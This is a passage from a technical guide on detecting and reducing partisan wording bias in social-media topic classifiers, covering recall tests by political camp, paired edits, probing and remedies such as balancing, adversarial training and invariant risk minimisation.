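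Not every study finds a group bias. *Evaluating how LLM annotations represent diverse views on contentious topics* (2025) compared the labels of three language models with those of human annotators on four datasets. The best predictor of a model's agreement with the annotators was how much they disagreed among themselves, not their demographics. The researchers conclude that social scientists can use such labels without substantial harm to the representation of particular groups. This is reassuring about whose judgements the models reproduce, but a topic classifier could agree equally well with Blue and Red annotators and still miss more posts by Red authors.

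### Slant in the text that models learn from

A prompted model has no keyword-labelled training data, but it has learned from an enormous amount of other text. In *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?*, Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues (2025) estimated the political mix of that text for three families of open models. They sampled between about 145,000 and 474,000 documents from each of six datasets. In the general text used for the first stages of training, left-leaning documents were 1.7 to 2.6 times as common as right-leaning ones. They were 6.3 times as common in a later dataset used to train models to follow instructions, and 4.5 times as common in one used to train them to give preferred answers.

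The models' positions on eight policy issues correlated strongly (0.88) with the positions in their training data. Eight issues is a small sample, though, and the correlation doesn't prove that the documents caused the models' positions. It also doesn't show that a model with left-leaning answers will be better at finding left-leaning posts.

The classifier that Ceron and colleagues built for the study did the opposite. They prompted two recent language models, with 27 and 31 billion parameters, to label documents as left-leaning, right-leaning or neutral, where "neutral" included documents with no political content. On news articles with human labels, the classifier found 75% of the right-leaning articles but only 59% of the left-leaning ones. With 627 and 1,148 articles in the two groups, a 16-point gap is too large to be due to chance. On a smaller set of 145 web documents, the figures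 were 89% and 81%, a gap that could be due to chance.

This is close to measuring a prompted classifier's recall by group, although it concerns political leaning rather than a single topic. If an archive held 1,000 articles from each side, a classifier with the same recall as on the news articles would correctly identify 590 left-leaning and 750 right-leaning ones. Ignoring false positives, that is about 1.3 right-leaning articles for every left-leaning one. A gap of that size could affect a comparison between the camps. The lower recall for left-leaning articles also suggests that the study's ratios understate how much more left-leaning than right-leaning text the training data contain.

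One possible explanation is that a model trained on mostly left-leaning text treats some of that text as neutral. Another is that the left-leaning articles in the test expressed their politics less openly. Telling these apart would require pairs of texts that differ only in partisan wording.

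## How can one test whether predictions follow the topic or the wording?

Four useful tests can help show whether a classifier responds to the subject or to one camp's language. They appear below from strongest to weakest evidence about errors on real posts. The strongest test counts the relevant posts that the classifier misses in each camp. It takes the most work and doesn't explain why the classifier missed them. The other three, which include comparing texts that differ only in wording, take less work and reveal more about the cause.

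### Recall and false positives in each camp

The researcher draws posts from each camp without using keywords and has people judge which are relevant. The judgements give each camp's recall and false-positive rate, which is the share of the camp's irrelevant posts that the classifier retrieves.

Suppose a classifier trained on Blue-leaning keywords runs on the archive from earlier, with 250,000 posts per camp. It retrieves 1,000 Red posts, of which 300 are irrelevant. Almost all of the 250,000 Red posts are irrelevant, so the false-positive rate is only about 0.12%, even though 30% of the retrieved Red posts are irrelevant. Measuring the false-positive rate takes little work, because people only have to read the posts that the classifier retrieved.

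Overall accuracy is no substitute for such a test, since a program that called every post in this archive irrelevant would be 99.6% accurate. When one class is much larger than the other, Wei, Zufall and Jia (2023), in *Operationalizing content moderation "accuracy" in the Digital Services Act*, recommend precision and recall instead.

If the classifier has learned Blue language, recall should be lower for Red posts and the false-positive rate should be higher for Blue ones. Finding both would be strong evidence that the classifier treats the groups unequally, but it would not prove that style is the cause. Red authors might instead discuss immigration more indirectly, or Blue authors might write more about related subjects, such as wars that produce refugees.

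The test should compare recall, the share of each camp's relevant posts that the classifier retrieves, rather than the number of posts retrieved, if the camps discuss the subject at different rates. If Blue authors wrote 1,500 relevant posts and Red authors wrote 500, a perfect classifier would retrieve three Blue posts for every Red one. To make the numbers equal, it would have to drop 1,000 relevant Blue posts or add 1,000 irrelevant Red ones. *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning* (2016) raises the same objection to demographic parity, a fairness rule that would, for example, make a bank approve loans at the same rate in every group. The paper instead proposes equal recall, which a perfect classifier always satisfies.

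### Who should judge relevance

If all the annotators share the same views, their labels may have the same biases as the classifier. *Annotators with Attitudes* (2021) found that more conservative annotators rated posts in African American English as more offensive and more racist. The effect is probably smaller when annotators judge whether a post is relevant to the topic, but a panel with mixed views is an inexpensive precaution.

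Stanley, Datta and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating Vaccine Buyer's Remorse*, had one Republican, one Democrat and one Independent label each of 2,000 YouTube comments for signs that someone regretted a vaccination, and took the majority answer. Paying the annotators cost about $800. For a topic classifier, recall is also worth calculating separately from each side's labels. If recall differs between the two camps' comments under both sets of labels, one side's idea of relevance can't explain the gap.

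But a mixed panel can't correct for a one-sided selection of posts. Because regret was rare, Stanley and colleagues used keywords and language models to choose their 2,000 comments, so their sample wouldn't be suitable for measuring recall.

Annotators also shouldn't see who wrote a post, because party names can influence human coders, as *High Risk of Political Bias in Black Box Emotion Inference Models* (2024) notes. Even with names hidden, a hashtag can reveal the author.

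### How many posts the test needs

The number of relevant posts needed from each camp is approximately

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

Here p₁ and p₂ are the recall values the test should be able to tell apart. The 1.96 limits false alarms to 5%, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance (the test's power) of detecting a gap of that size if it exists. For recall of 80% and 70%, the formula gives 7.84 × 0.37 / 0.01, or about 290 relevant posts per camp.

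| Recall in the two camps | Relevant posts per camp | Random posts to read per camp if 0.4% are relevant |
|---|---|---|
| 80% and 60% | about 80 | about 20,000 |
| 80% and 70% | about 290 | about 73,000 |
| 80% and 75% | about 1,090 | about 270,000 |

Three judgements on each of 145,000 posts would cost about $58,000 at the rates Stanley and colleagues paid. Few research projects could afford this to check one classifier.

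Sampling by score band reduces the cost. The researcher sorts each camp's posts by the classifier's score, reads a larger share of the high-scoring ones, and weights the results to correct for this. For the Red half of the archive, the figures might be:

| Score band | Posts | Posts read | Relevant among those read | Weight | Estimated relevant posts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Above the cutoff | 1,000 | 200 | 140 | 5 | 700 |
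| Middle | 9,000 | 3,000 | 80 | 3 | 240 |
| Bottom | 240,000 | 500 | 0 | 480 | 0 |

The weight is the number of posts in the band divided by the number read. The classifier found an estimated 700 of 940 relevant posts, so recall is about 74%. Without the weights, recall would be 140 of 220, or 64%, and would depend on how many posts the researcher chose to read in each band.

Wei and colleagues showed in simulations that this method can estimate recall much more efficiently than random sampling. The classifier doesn't have to be good or fair, because a poor one makes the estimate less precise but doesn't bias it. The scores can also come from another model, which may be wise here because a classifier biased against Red posts would put many relevant ones in the bottom band, where they are hardest to find.

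The recall estimate is weakest in the bottom band, where one relevant post among the 500 would stand for 480 posts and lower the estimate from 74% to 49%. *Agile Modeling* (2023), which used score bands to test image classifiers, warned about such extreme weights and left them out. Leaving them out can be acceptable for comparing classifiers on a set of hard examples, but not for estimating recall.

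Finding no relevant posts among 500 is only weak evidence that few were missed. By a standard rule of thumb, the true share could still be as high as 3/500, or 1,440 missed posts. To be fairly sure that the band holds no more than 100 relevant posts, someone would have to read about 7,200 of its posts and find none relevant. This brings the total to 10,400 posts per camp, about a seventh of what a random sample would need to detect a ten-point gap.

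To reduce labelling further, *Low-Shot Validation* (2021) bases each item's chance of selection on the model's predictions. It was designed for rare categories, where many other label-saving methods don't work because they need hundreds or thousands of labels to start with.

### Relevant posts without a training keyword

The same labelled sample can show how well the classifier does on relevant posts that contain none of its training keywords, and therefore how much it learned beyond the keyword list.

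In the archive, the keyword list matches 600 of the 1,000 relevant Blue posts and 150 of the 1,000 relevant Red ones. Suppose the classifier finds all of these and half of the other relevant posts in each camp. Its recall is then 80% for Blue (600 + 200) and 57.5% for Red (150 + 425). The 22.5-point gap comes entirely from the list matching more Blue posts, because the classifier does equally well on both camps' posts that contain none of the keywords.

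If the classifier instead found half of the remaining Blue posts but only a fifth of the remaining Red ones, Red recall would be 32%, and the classifier itself would have added bias. Better keywords could fix the problem in the first case but might fix only part of it in the second.

If the classifier's false-positive rate is low, high recall on these posts shows that it has learned more than the keyword list, but not necessarily that it has learned the topic. Some posts contain a close variant of a keyword, such as "illegals" when the list contains "illegal alien". Others may score highly because they resemble the training posts in style.

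### Crossing topic with wording

In ordinary data, topic and group language often occur together, so a classifier can be right for the wrong reason. A crossed test set separates them by including equal numbers of posts for every combination. These examples are invented:

| | Blue wording | Red wording |
|---|---|---|
| About immigration | Undocumented immigrants deserve a lawyer too. #ImWithHer | Send every illegal alien home. #MAGA |
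| Not about immigration | Knocking on doors for her all weekend. #ImWithHer | Huge line outside the rally tonight. #MAGA |

For a classifier suspected of favouring Blue, the decisive posts are off-topic posts in Blue wording and on-topic posts in Red wording. A classifier that relied only on style would get all of these wrong and the rest right, so its accuracy would be 50%. On new keyword-labelled data like the archive's, where 80% of the relevant examples and half of the irrelevant ones are Blue, it would be 65% accurate and would appear to have learned something about immigration.

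Average scores can reveal a weaker effect that doesn't yet cause errors. Suppose on-topic posts average 0.90 in Blue wording and 0.60 in Red, while off-topic posts average 0.20 and 0.05. The topic raises the score by 0.70 within Blue wording and 0.55 within Red, or about 0.63 on average. Compared with Red wording, Blue wording raises it by 0.30 for on-topic posts and 0.15 for off-topic ones, or about 0.23 on average. This classifier mostly follows the topic, but on-topic Red posts score much closer to a cutoff of 0.5, so more of them will fall below it.

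Ravuru and Srivastava (2026), in *UNMASK*, sorted real comments into 16 cells by whether they were toxic and which of eight identity groups they mentioned. BERT was 92.6% accurate overall but only 59.0% accurate in its worst cell.

The off-topic posts in a crossed test set should be political too. If they were about football or dinner, a classifier could pass just by recognising politics. The on-topic posts should cover the same subtopics in both wordings. If the Red posts were mostly about the border and the Blue posts mostly about the travel ban, a difference in scores could come from the subtopic rather than the wording.

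Because the researcher chooses the posts, this test doesn't require searching for rare relevant ones, but it also can't measure how many relevant posts the classifier misses in the archive. A classifier might fail badly on a combination of topic and wording that almost never occurs there, and so miss few posts because of it.

### Paired edits

Even well-matched posts differ in many ways, but a researcher can edit a single post to change one thing and keep the rest. Kaushik, Hovy and Lipton (2019) used an early version of this idea in *Learning the Difference that Makes a Difference with Counterfactually-Augmented Data*. They had people revise texts just enough to change the correct label, and classifiers trained on the originals failed on the revised versions. *Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Text Classification via Automatically Generated Counterfactuals* (2020) reports drops in accuracy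 of 10% to 37% on such human-written revisions.

To test for group language, the most useful edits do the opposite and change the wording while keeping the topic. The table applies this to one of the invented posts from earlier, with invented scores from a classifier trained on Blue-leaning keywords:

| Version | Change | Score |
|---|---|---|
| County jail let another illegal alien walk. #MAGA | original | 0.42 |
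| County jail let another illegal alien walk. | hashtag removed | 0.51 |
| County jail let another illegal alien walk. #ImWithHer | hashtag swapped | 0.58 |
| County jail let another undocumented immigrant walk. #MAGA | phrase swapped | 0.83 |
| County jail let another shoplifter walk. #MAGA | topic changed | 0.06 |

The last row shows that the classifier responds to the topic, since the score falls from 0.42 to 0.06 when the post stops being about immigration. But removing the hashtag raises the score by 0.09, although the topic stays the same. With a cutoff of 0.5, the classifier would miss the post because of #MAGA alone. Swapping the hashtag has a larger effect, but few people would write "illegal alien" next to #ImWithHer, so the model may partly be reacting to the unusual combination.

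The phrase swap has the largest effect and is the hardest to interpret. "Illegal alien" and "undocumented immigrant" express different attitudes and are used by different groups, and only the second was a training keyword here. Webson and colleagues use almost the same pair as an example of terms that refer to the same people but have different connotations. The rise of 0.41 is a fault in any case, because the post is equally relevant in both versions, but it doesn't show whether the classifier responded to the author's group, the attitude towards immigrants or a memorised keyword.

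Testing more versions can help separate these explanations. "Illegal immigrant" leans almost as strongly Red as "illegal alien" in the tweets Guo and colleagues studied, so group would probably not explain a large difference between the scores for those two phrases. If another Blue-leaning phrase that wasn't on the training list raised the score much less than "undocumented immigrant" did, memorisation would be the more likely explanation.

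One edited sentence is weak evidence, so the researcher should average the change in the model's prediction over many posts. Even then, the result applies only to the cues the researcher thought to edit.

### Finding cues automatically

Ravuru and Srivastava automated the search for cues as well as the edits. They mainly tested BERT and RoBERTa on natural language inference, in which a model decides whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it, or does neither. These models are old, but the procedure works with any classifier that outputs probabilities.

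Researchers first showed a language model training examples without their labels and asked it for superficial patterns. Each pattern had to be a short piece of code that returns true or false for any text, such as whether the second sentence contains "not", "never" or a similar word. The model produced 625 candidates, and 172 remained after faulty and duplicate rules were removed.

They then kept a cue only if it was clearly associated with a label in one part of the data and again in a separate part. The odds of the label also had to be at least 1.5 times as high with the cue as without it. After removing overlapping cues, they kept the ten with the best scores.

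They then looked at examples where the cue pointed to the wrong label. For instance, a second sentence might contain "not" without contradicting the first. If a model still predicted a contradiction more often than it did for examples without the cue, they kept the cue in the test. All ten cues met this criterion for both models.

Finally, a language model edited the texts to remove each cue without changing the correct answer. The code confirmed that the cue was gone, and a second language model checked the answer. Ravuru and Srivastava counted a cue as used if removing it lowered the probability of the associated label by more than 3 percentage points on average and the drop was statistically significant.

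This confirmed nine of the ten cues for BERT but only six for RoBERTa, although both had trained on the same data. The models differed most clearly on pairs with a word such as "there" or "is" in the first sentence and "no" or "none" in the second. The odds of a contradiction were 5.4 times as high for these pairs. Removing the cue clearly changed BERT's predictions but had no detectable effect on RoBERTa's in 78 pairs of original and edited texts.

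The one cue that failed for both models had the strongest association, with an odds ratio of 10. This is weak evidence for Ravuru and Srivastava's interpretation that a strong correlation doesn't guarantee that a model uses the cue, because they had only 27 pairs for it. The average change was 7.4 points, close to the 7.9 points for negation, which they confirmed with 421 pairs, so the models may well have used both cues.

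They also tried the method on film reviews, where it found strongly predictive words such as "terrible" and "excellent". It could test five cues in one dataset and eight in another, and confirmed none. BERT may still have used those words, because the edits had to keep a negative review negative, so other negative wording remained after "terrible" was removed. The result suggests that the classifier responded to the meaning and didn't depend on one particular word. A good topic classifier should likewise give about the same score when a paraphrase replaces "asylum".

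A human reviewer checked 100 of the edits and found that 94 had kept the correct label. However, the method often removed several cues from a text at once, so the measured effect can overstate what a single cue contributed.

This method would help check hashtags and listed phrases in a topic classifier, but it could miss much of a group's style. In the archive, the Blue hashtag appears in 17% of relevant examples and 12.5% of irrelevant ones, an odds ratio of 1.43, just under the minimum of 1.5. The Red hashtag would meet the minimum as a sign of irrelevance, with a ratio of 1.64. A lower minimum would catch both, but many other signs of group membership are even weaker. Ravuru and Srivastava acknowledge that their rules can't capture topic and style bias, which is a serious limitation for this use.

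### Word-importance scores

Another way to look for shortcuts is to calculate which words in a post contributed most to its score. Methods for doing this include, for example, measuring how sensitive the output is to small changes in each word's vector, or hiding words and seeing how the score changes. Different methods can disagree about the same prediction. *Will You Find These Shortcuts?* (Bastings, Ebert and colleagues, 2021) shows a film review in which one method ranked "eastwood" as the most important word, two ranked it as the least important and a fourth ranked it in between.

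To find out which methods to trust, researchers planted shortcuts in the training data. They inserted made-up words into some texts and let these words, alone or in combination, determine the labels. The models learned the rule almost perfectly, while their accuracy on ordinary texts fell by at most 0.6 percentage points, so an ordinary test would not have revealed the shortcut.

For BERT, a simple sensitivity-based method ranked the planted words highest at least 99% of the time in seven of nine experiments, and 87% of the time in the worst one. Some versions of integrated gradients, a more elaborate method, did so less than 50% of the time in most experiments. For an LSTM, the simple method found only about half of the planted words in six of the nine experiments. Before using word-importance scores, a researcher should plant a known shortcut in a copy of the training data and check that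 the method finds it in the same kind of model.

Even accurate word-importance scores don't show whether a classifier should have used a word. Wang and Culotta (2020), in *Identifying Spurious Correlations for Robust Text Classification*, trained a separate program to tell misleading words, such as a director's name in a film review, from real evidence. That distinction isn't enough for partisan topic words, which indicate both the topic and the author's camp. Word-importance scores are most useful for suggesting which cues to edit. They are less useful for a style spread thinly over a whole post, since no single word would stand out.

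### Predicting the author's camp from inside the model

A probe is a small classifier trained to predict something from a model's internal numbers. If a probe can distinguish Blue authors from Red ones using the numbers a topic classifier computes for each post, those numbers contain information about the author's camp. This doesn't show that the classifier uses that information to judge relevance.

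Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020) showed in *Probing the Probing Paradigm* that a model can contain information that doesn't help with its task. They trained models on pairs of sentences that were all in the past tense, so tense couldn't help. Probes could still tell past from present with roughly 80% accuracy, compared with 50% for guessing, and did about as well when the training sentences varied in tense. Much of the information came from the pretrained word vectors. A topic classifier built on a pretrained model could similarly contain information about political style that it never uses.

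*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of methods for studying the internals of AI models, notes that probing alone doesn't show whether a model depends on the information a probe finds. This is still the accepted view. A failed probe isn't conclusive either, because the probe may be too simple to find information that is there.

*Amnesic Probing* (2020) proposes a stronger test, which removes the information a probe has found from the classifier's internal numbers and checks whether the predictions change. But the probe must have found the right information. In the archive's training data, 80% of the posts about immigration are Blue. A probe could predict the author's camp with 65% accuracy by guessing Blue for these posts and Red for all others, without detecting any political style. Removing what this probe had found would remove the topic. The classifier would get worse,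 and the researcher might wrongly conclude that it had relied on the author's camp.

Kumar, Tan and Sharma (2022), in *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection*, proved that a probe can use features that are only correlated with the concept it is meant to detect, even when it could be perfectly accurate without them. In their experiments, removing the concept with a probe did more damage to the main task as the correlation grew, and could reduce a classifier to guessing. Training the probe on a crossed set, where the topic and the author's camp are uncorrelated, should reduce this problem. If the probe still succeeds, paired edits can test whether the camp's language changes the topic score.

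## Which remedies work, and what do they cost?

If tests show that a classifier favours one camp's language, the researcher can change the training data or the training method. It makes sense to start with the data, because a training method can do little about kinds of posts that are missing from the relevant examples. The archive from earlier illustrates the effect of each change. Its keyword list matches 600 of the 1,000 relevant Blue posts and 150 of the 1,000 relevant Red ones, and 750 random posts without a keyword serve as irrelevant examples.

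### Adding the other camp's keywords

The easiest remedy is to ask people from both camps for keywords. In the archive, "illegal alien" occurs in 340 of the 850 relevant Red posts that the list misses, so adding it raises the number of Red matches from 150 to 490. If it brings in no Blue posts, the Blue share of the relevant examples falls from 80% to 55%, and the likelihood ratio of the Blue campaign hashtag falls from 1.36 to 1.06, which removes most of the hashtag's value as a shortcut.

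Guo and colleagues trained each of their three models on a full keyword list and on two one-sided lists for each subject. The full list gave higher precision in all 12 comparisons, by 4 to 24 percentage points. Some of the gain probably came from having more examples, since the full immigration list supplied three times as many relevant ones as the Red-leaning list. The cutoffs also favoured the full list because they were close to the number of tweets it matched.

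This remedy requires contributors who know each camp's vocabulary, but it doesn't require knowing who wrote any post. It misses words that none of the contributors remember. King and colleagues found that people have more trouble recalling relevant words than judging whether a given word is relevant, so showing contributors candidate phrases from each camp's posts should work better than asking them for a list from memory. The list will still miss some posts. "Finish the fence!" matches only if someone lists "fence", which would also match posts about gardens.

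### Balancing the camps

If the researcher knows each author's camp, she can make it useless for predicting the label. To do this, she gives Blue authors the same share of the relevant examples as of the irrelevant ones:

| Examples | Blue | Red | Share with the Blue hashtag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relevant, original | 600 | 150 | 17% |
| Irrelevant, original | 375 | 375 | 12.5% |
| Relevant, balanced | 150 | 150 | 12.5% |
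| Irrelevant, balanced | 150 | 150 | 12.5% |

The hashtag's likelihood ratio is now exactly 1. If the irrelevant examples had come from a source with 70% Red authors, balancing only the relevant ones would have left the ratio at 1.32.

The table uses subsetting, which discards examples from the larger groups and here leaves 600 of the original 1,500. *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining* (Hill, LaBonte and colleagues, 2025) describes two alternatives that keep all the data. Upsampling draws examples from the smaller group more often, and upweighting multiplies their contribution to the loss, the measure of error that training reduces. With upweighting, each relevant Red post in the archive would get a weight of 4. But if one account wrote 15 of those 150 posts, its habits would count as much as if it had written 60.

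Balancing requires knowing which camp each author in the training data belongs to, but not the camps of authors whose posts the classifier will later score. It doesn't add new kinds of posts or stop a classifier from copying the keyword list.

### Labelling posts from outside the list

Reading a random sample of the archive removes the dependence on keywords and requires no knowledge of the camps. But only 0.4% of the posts are relevant, so someone has to read 250 posts, on average, to find each relevant one.

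A classifier's scores can shorten the search for relevant posts. In the score-band example from the previous section, reading 3,200 Red posts from the top two bands turned up 220 relevant ones. To find as many by random sampling, a researcher would have to read about 55,000 posts. She can add such posts to the training data, as long as she keeps others aside for testing.

A sample chosen by a biased classifier will contain few of the posts that the classifier rates too low. Picking the top posts within each camp helps, because Red posts are then ranked only against other Red posts, and a penalty shared by all of them doesn't change their order. It doesn't help find relevant posts whose wording the classifier doesn't recognise at all. Labelling only keyword matches is worse, and the classifier that mistook football for abuse was trained this way.

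Language models have made labelling much cheaper. At the price Joh and colleagues paid, a model could label all 500,000 posts in the archive for about 80 cents. The model may recognise one camp's posts more reliably than the other's, so the savings are best spent on having people check its recall in each camp.

### Weighting by labelling propensity

Weighting can correct the counts if the researcher knows how likely each camp's relevant posts are to get a label. Bekker and colleagues give a labelled text with propensity e a weight of 1/e as a relevant example. They also add a copy of it as an irrelevant example with a weight of 1 − 1/e, which is negative. The copy compensates for relevant posts without a label, which the training data count as irrelevant. For the whole archive, the sums are:

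| | Blue | Red |
|---|---|---|
| Labelling propensity | 0.6 | 0.15 |
| Weight as a relevant example | 1.67 | 6.67 |
| Weight of the irrelevant copy | −0.67 | −5.67 |
| Total relevant | 600 × 1.67 = 1,000 | 150 × 6.67 = 1,000 |
| Total irrelevant | 249,400 − 400 = 249,000 | 249,850 − 850 = 249,000 |

Both totals are right for both camps, but they depend heavily on the propensities. If the researcher set the Red propensity to 0.30, she would count 500 relevant Red posts instead of 1,000, and at 0.075 she would count 2,000. Bekker and colleagues expect underestimating a propensity to do more harm than overestimating it.

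In tests on eight datasets, a version that estimates propensity and relevance together did significantly better than counting all unlabelled examples as irrelevant, and better than methods that assume a single propensity. Those methods sometimes did worse than making no correction.

However, every positive example in those tests had a propensity between 0.2 and 0.8, whereas a relevant post without a keyword has a propensity of 0. The method fits labels from users who tag their own posts better, because any relevant post then has some chance of being tagged.

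### Training the classifier to hide the author's camp

Guo and colleagues proposed a remedy that changes the training instead of the data. It is a form of adversarial training, in which one part of a network learns to predict something while another part learns to make it harder to predict.

An encoder (BERT, or a small network on top of GloVe or ELMo) turns each tweet into a vector. One output layer uses the vector to predict whether the tweet is relevant, and another uses it to predict whether the author is Blue or Red. Each has its own loss, averaged over the N training tweets:

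L_r = −(1/N) Σ ln(probability given to the correct relevance label)

L_g = −(1/N) Σ ln(probability given to the correct camp)

Each output layer learns to reduce its own loss. The encoder learns to reduce

L_r − α L_g

so it benefits when the camp predictor does badly. In practice, training works by computing a gradient, which gives the direction in which to adjust each parameter. A gradient reversal layer between the camp predictor and the encoder flips the sign, so the encoder moves away from whatever would help to identify the camp. Guo and colleagues raised α gradually from 0 to 1.

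Suppose one encoder gives a relevance loss of 0.20 and a camp loss of 0.30, for a total of −0.10 when α is 1. Another gives 0.25 and 0.69, for a total of −0.44. A camp loss of 0.69 is what the camp predictor would get by guessing. Training would select the second encoder because its total is lower, although its relevance predictions are slightly worse.

The next table gives precision before and after adding the camp predictor:

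| Training set | GloVe | ELMo | BERT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Immigration, Blue-leaning | 0.77 → 0.72 | 0.86 → 0.84 | 0.74 → 0.86 |
| Immigration, Red-leaning | 0.68 → 0.63 | 0.69 → 0.59 | 0.69 → 0.65 |
| Immigration, full list | 0.88 → 0.86 | 0.93 → 0.82 | 0.89 → 0.90 |
| Gun control, Blue-leaning | 0.74 → 0.31 | 0.77 → 0.66 | 0.79 → 0.87 |
| Gun control, Red-leaning | 0.66 → 0.65 | 0.75 → 0.71 | 0.59 → 0.71 |
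| Gun control, full list | 0.85 → 0.73 | 0.82 → 0.73 | 0.83 → 0.79 |

Guo and colleagues conclude that the method reduces bias with little or no loss of accuracy and works especially well for BERT. The table supports this only in part. Precision fell in all 12 settings with GloVe or ELMo. BERT's precision rose in four settings and fell in two, for an average gain of about 4 points, but with 100 judged tweets per result, the margin of error on that average is about 5 points. Taken individually, the rise from 0.74 to 0.86 is just statistically significant, while the rise from 0.59 to 0.71 is not.

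The GloVe classifier's drop from 0.74 to 0.31 is far too large to be sampling error. The remedy left it scoring below a search for the training keywords, which had scored 0.44.

The log odds ratios changed as follows:

| Training set | GloVe | ELMo | BERT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Immigration, Blue-leaning | 0.69 → 0.54 | 0.60 → 0.52 | 0.62 → 0.57 |
| Immigration, Red-leaning | 0.10 → 0.07 | 0.14 → −0.12 | 0.14 → 0.12 |
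| Immigration, full list | 0.43 → 0.43 | 0.45 → 0.34 | 0.40 → 0.47 |
| Gun control, Blue-leaning | 0.82 → 0.77 | 0.84 → 0.35 | 0.94 → 0.70 |
| Gun control, Red-leaning | −0.08 → 0.01 | −0.02 → 0.01 | 0.05 → 0.00 |
| Gun control, full list | 0.58 → 0.14 | 0.31 → 0.10 | 0.62 → 0.23 |

The lean moved closer to zero in 16 of the 18 settings, which is good evidence that the method changes which tweets the classifiers return. But zero may not be the right target. If Blue authors did write more about gun control, as the full list's lean of 0.61 suggests, then the three classifiers in the last row became both less representative and less precise. Lower precision can itself pull the lean towards zero, because irrelevant tweets from both camps dilute the result.

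The training data may also have made the encoder's task impossible. In the Blue-leaning gun control set, the relevant examples were about 8 to 1 Blue. Someone who knew only whether a tweet was relevant could identify the author's camp about 69% of the time, by guessing Blue for relevant tweets and guessing at random for the rest. The encoder therefore can't hide the camp completely without also hiding the topic. This might help explain why GloVe collapsed there, although BERT improved on the same data. Balancing the camps first would remove the conflict, but Guo and colleagues don't report trying it.

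To use the method, someone must already suspect political bias and know each training author's political camp. If the training data lacks posts from one camp, the method can't add them. It also doesn't stop a classifier from relying on the listed keywords, except where they reveal an author's camp.

### Group information that survives

Even when the camp predictor fails, the encoder may still retain the information. Elazar and Goldberg (2018) tested this on tweets in *Adversarial Removal of Demographic Attributes from Text Data*. They trained classifiers on simple tasks, such as predicting whether a tweet mentioned another user, and used adversarial training to hide the author's race, gender or age, with dialect as a proxy for race.

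In a sentiment task, the built-in predictor predicted race with 49% accuracy, no better than guessing. Elazar and Goldberg then froze the encoder and trained a new predictor of the same design on its vectors, which reached 56.0%, and 59.7% on tweets not used in the adversarial training. In the mention task, a new predictor reached 63.1%. Without adversarial training, the figures were 64.5% for sentiment and 71.5% for mentions, so the method removed only some of the information.

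Larger predictors, heavier weights and groups of up to five predictors helped in some settings and hurt in others. Part of the leftover information came from rare words. Elazar and Goldberg suggest that training adjusts these words too seldom to remove their association with a group. In political data, uncommon slogans and spellings could stay associated with a group for the same reason.

They also found that balanced data don't prevent a model from encoding the group. The 64.5% came from training data in which race and sentiment were unrelated. When each group wrote 80% of a different sentiment class, the figure rose to 73.5%.

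Anyone who uses adversarial training should afterwards train a new model to predict the group from the classifier's representations, which Guo and colleagues don't report doing. Even if the new model succeeds, the classifier may not use the group information to judge relevance, so recall by group is the more important check.

### Penalising cues that vary between sources

Invariant risk minimisation doesn't need to know which cue is the shortcut. It requires training data from two or more environments, meaning sources in which the real evidence works equally well but the shortcut's strength differs. The aim is a classifier that is the best available in every environment at once. The usual version minimises

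Σ over environments of [ R + λ × (slope of R at w = 1)² ]

Here R is the average loss in one environment, and w is a number that multiplies all of the classifier's scores. If the slope of R with respect to w isn't zero, making the scores slightly more or less extreme would reduce the loss in that environment, so the classifier isn't optimal there. The number λ sets how heavily a nonzero slope counts against the classifier.

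Suppose a classifier's only cue points to the correct label 70% of the time in one environment and 90% in the other. Ordinary training on the pooled data treats the cue as 80% reliable, which is too high for the first environment and too low for the second. The losses add up to 1.0, but with λ at 100 the penalties add another 3.8. Ignoring the cue and guessing scores better under the method, with a total loss of 1.4 and no penalty. A cue that was right 80% of the time in both environments would add no penalty.

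Grunenwald, Crabbé and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling Spurious Correlations*, tested this on three kinds of shortcut and three datasets. The test closest to keyword labelling used 127,600 news articles on four broad topics. They selected training articles so that length partly predicted the topic: 70% of articles had the typical length for their topic in one environment, and 90% did in the other. Like a keyword list, this creates a link to the topic through the choice of texts.

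| Test articles | Ordinary training | Invariant risk minimisation |
|---|---|---|
| Length hints at the topic as in training | 92.6% | 88.1% |
| Length points to the wrong topic | 75.6% | 83.6% |

The method gained 8 points when the shortcut reversed and lost 4.5 when it didn't. If new articles were a mixture of the two kinds, the method would help overall only if more than about 36% of them came from the reversed set. Across all nine combinations of shortcut and dataset, it gained 6.9 to 58.1 points under reversal and lost 2.2 to 11.7 without it.

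Grunenwald and colleagues created these shortcuts artificially, by inserting words or selecting texts by length or star rating. A political style is much more diffuse than such shortcuts. The researchers also froze the encoder, a smaller version of BERT, and trained only the last layer. They warn that a network with more trainable parameters may satisfy the penalty without becoming more robust.

A more realistic test used biographies, in which words that reveal gender also hint at profession. On examples where the usual link between gender and profession was reversed, the remedy raised average accuracy from 43.4% to 78.8%. The gain was larger for similar professions, probably because the text offered less other evidence to tell them apart. So a classifier should rely more on a style shortcut when it has to separate immigration from other politics than when it has to separate immigration from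 football. Here too, the researchers encouraged the model to use the shortcut by giving a quarter of the training examples the wrong label.

Partisan topic words are harder to handle because they carry meaning as well as bias. Grunenwald and colleagues studied a comparable case by inserting actors' names into film reviews. In the training data, Morgan Freeman's name usually appeared in positive reviews and Adam Sandler's in negative ones. A strong penalty raised accuracy on reviews with a misleading name from 57.4% to 67.1%, but lowered accuracy on unaltered reviews from 75.9% to 71.6%. The model also overcorrected, since adding Adam Sandler's name to positive reviews now raised its accuracy on them by about 5 points. A weaker penalty did not reduce accuracy but left most of the model's sensitivity to names in place.

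A natural application would treat data from Blue-leaning and Red-leaning keywords as two environments, but nobody seems to have published a test of this. #ImWithHer would predict relevance better in the Blue set than in the Red one, so the penalty should reduce its weight. But "illegal alien" would also look unstable, since it is a listed keyword in the Red set and rare among the relevant examples in the Blue one. The method might therefore stop the classifier from copying either list but also make it worse at recognising partisan names for the subject. Words common to both sets, such as "border", would probably gain weight.

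The two sets would have to differ enough in how strong the shortcut is. Grunenwald and colleagues found that the method does nothing when the shortcut is equally strong in both environments, and that it generally works better as the difference grows. They also cite earlier work in which natural genres of text made poor environments, while environments built to differ in a known bias worked better.

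### Raising the accuracy of the worst group

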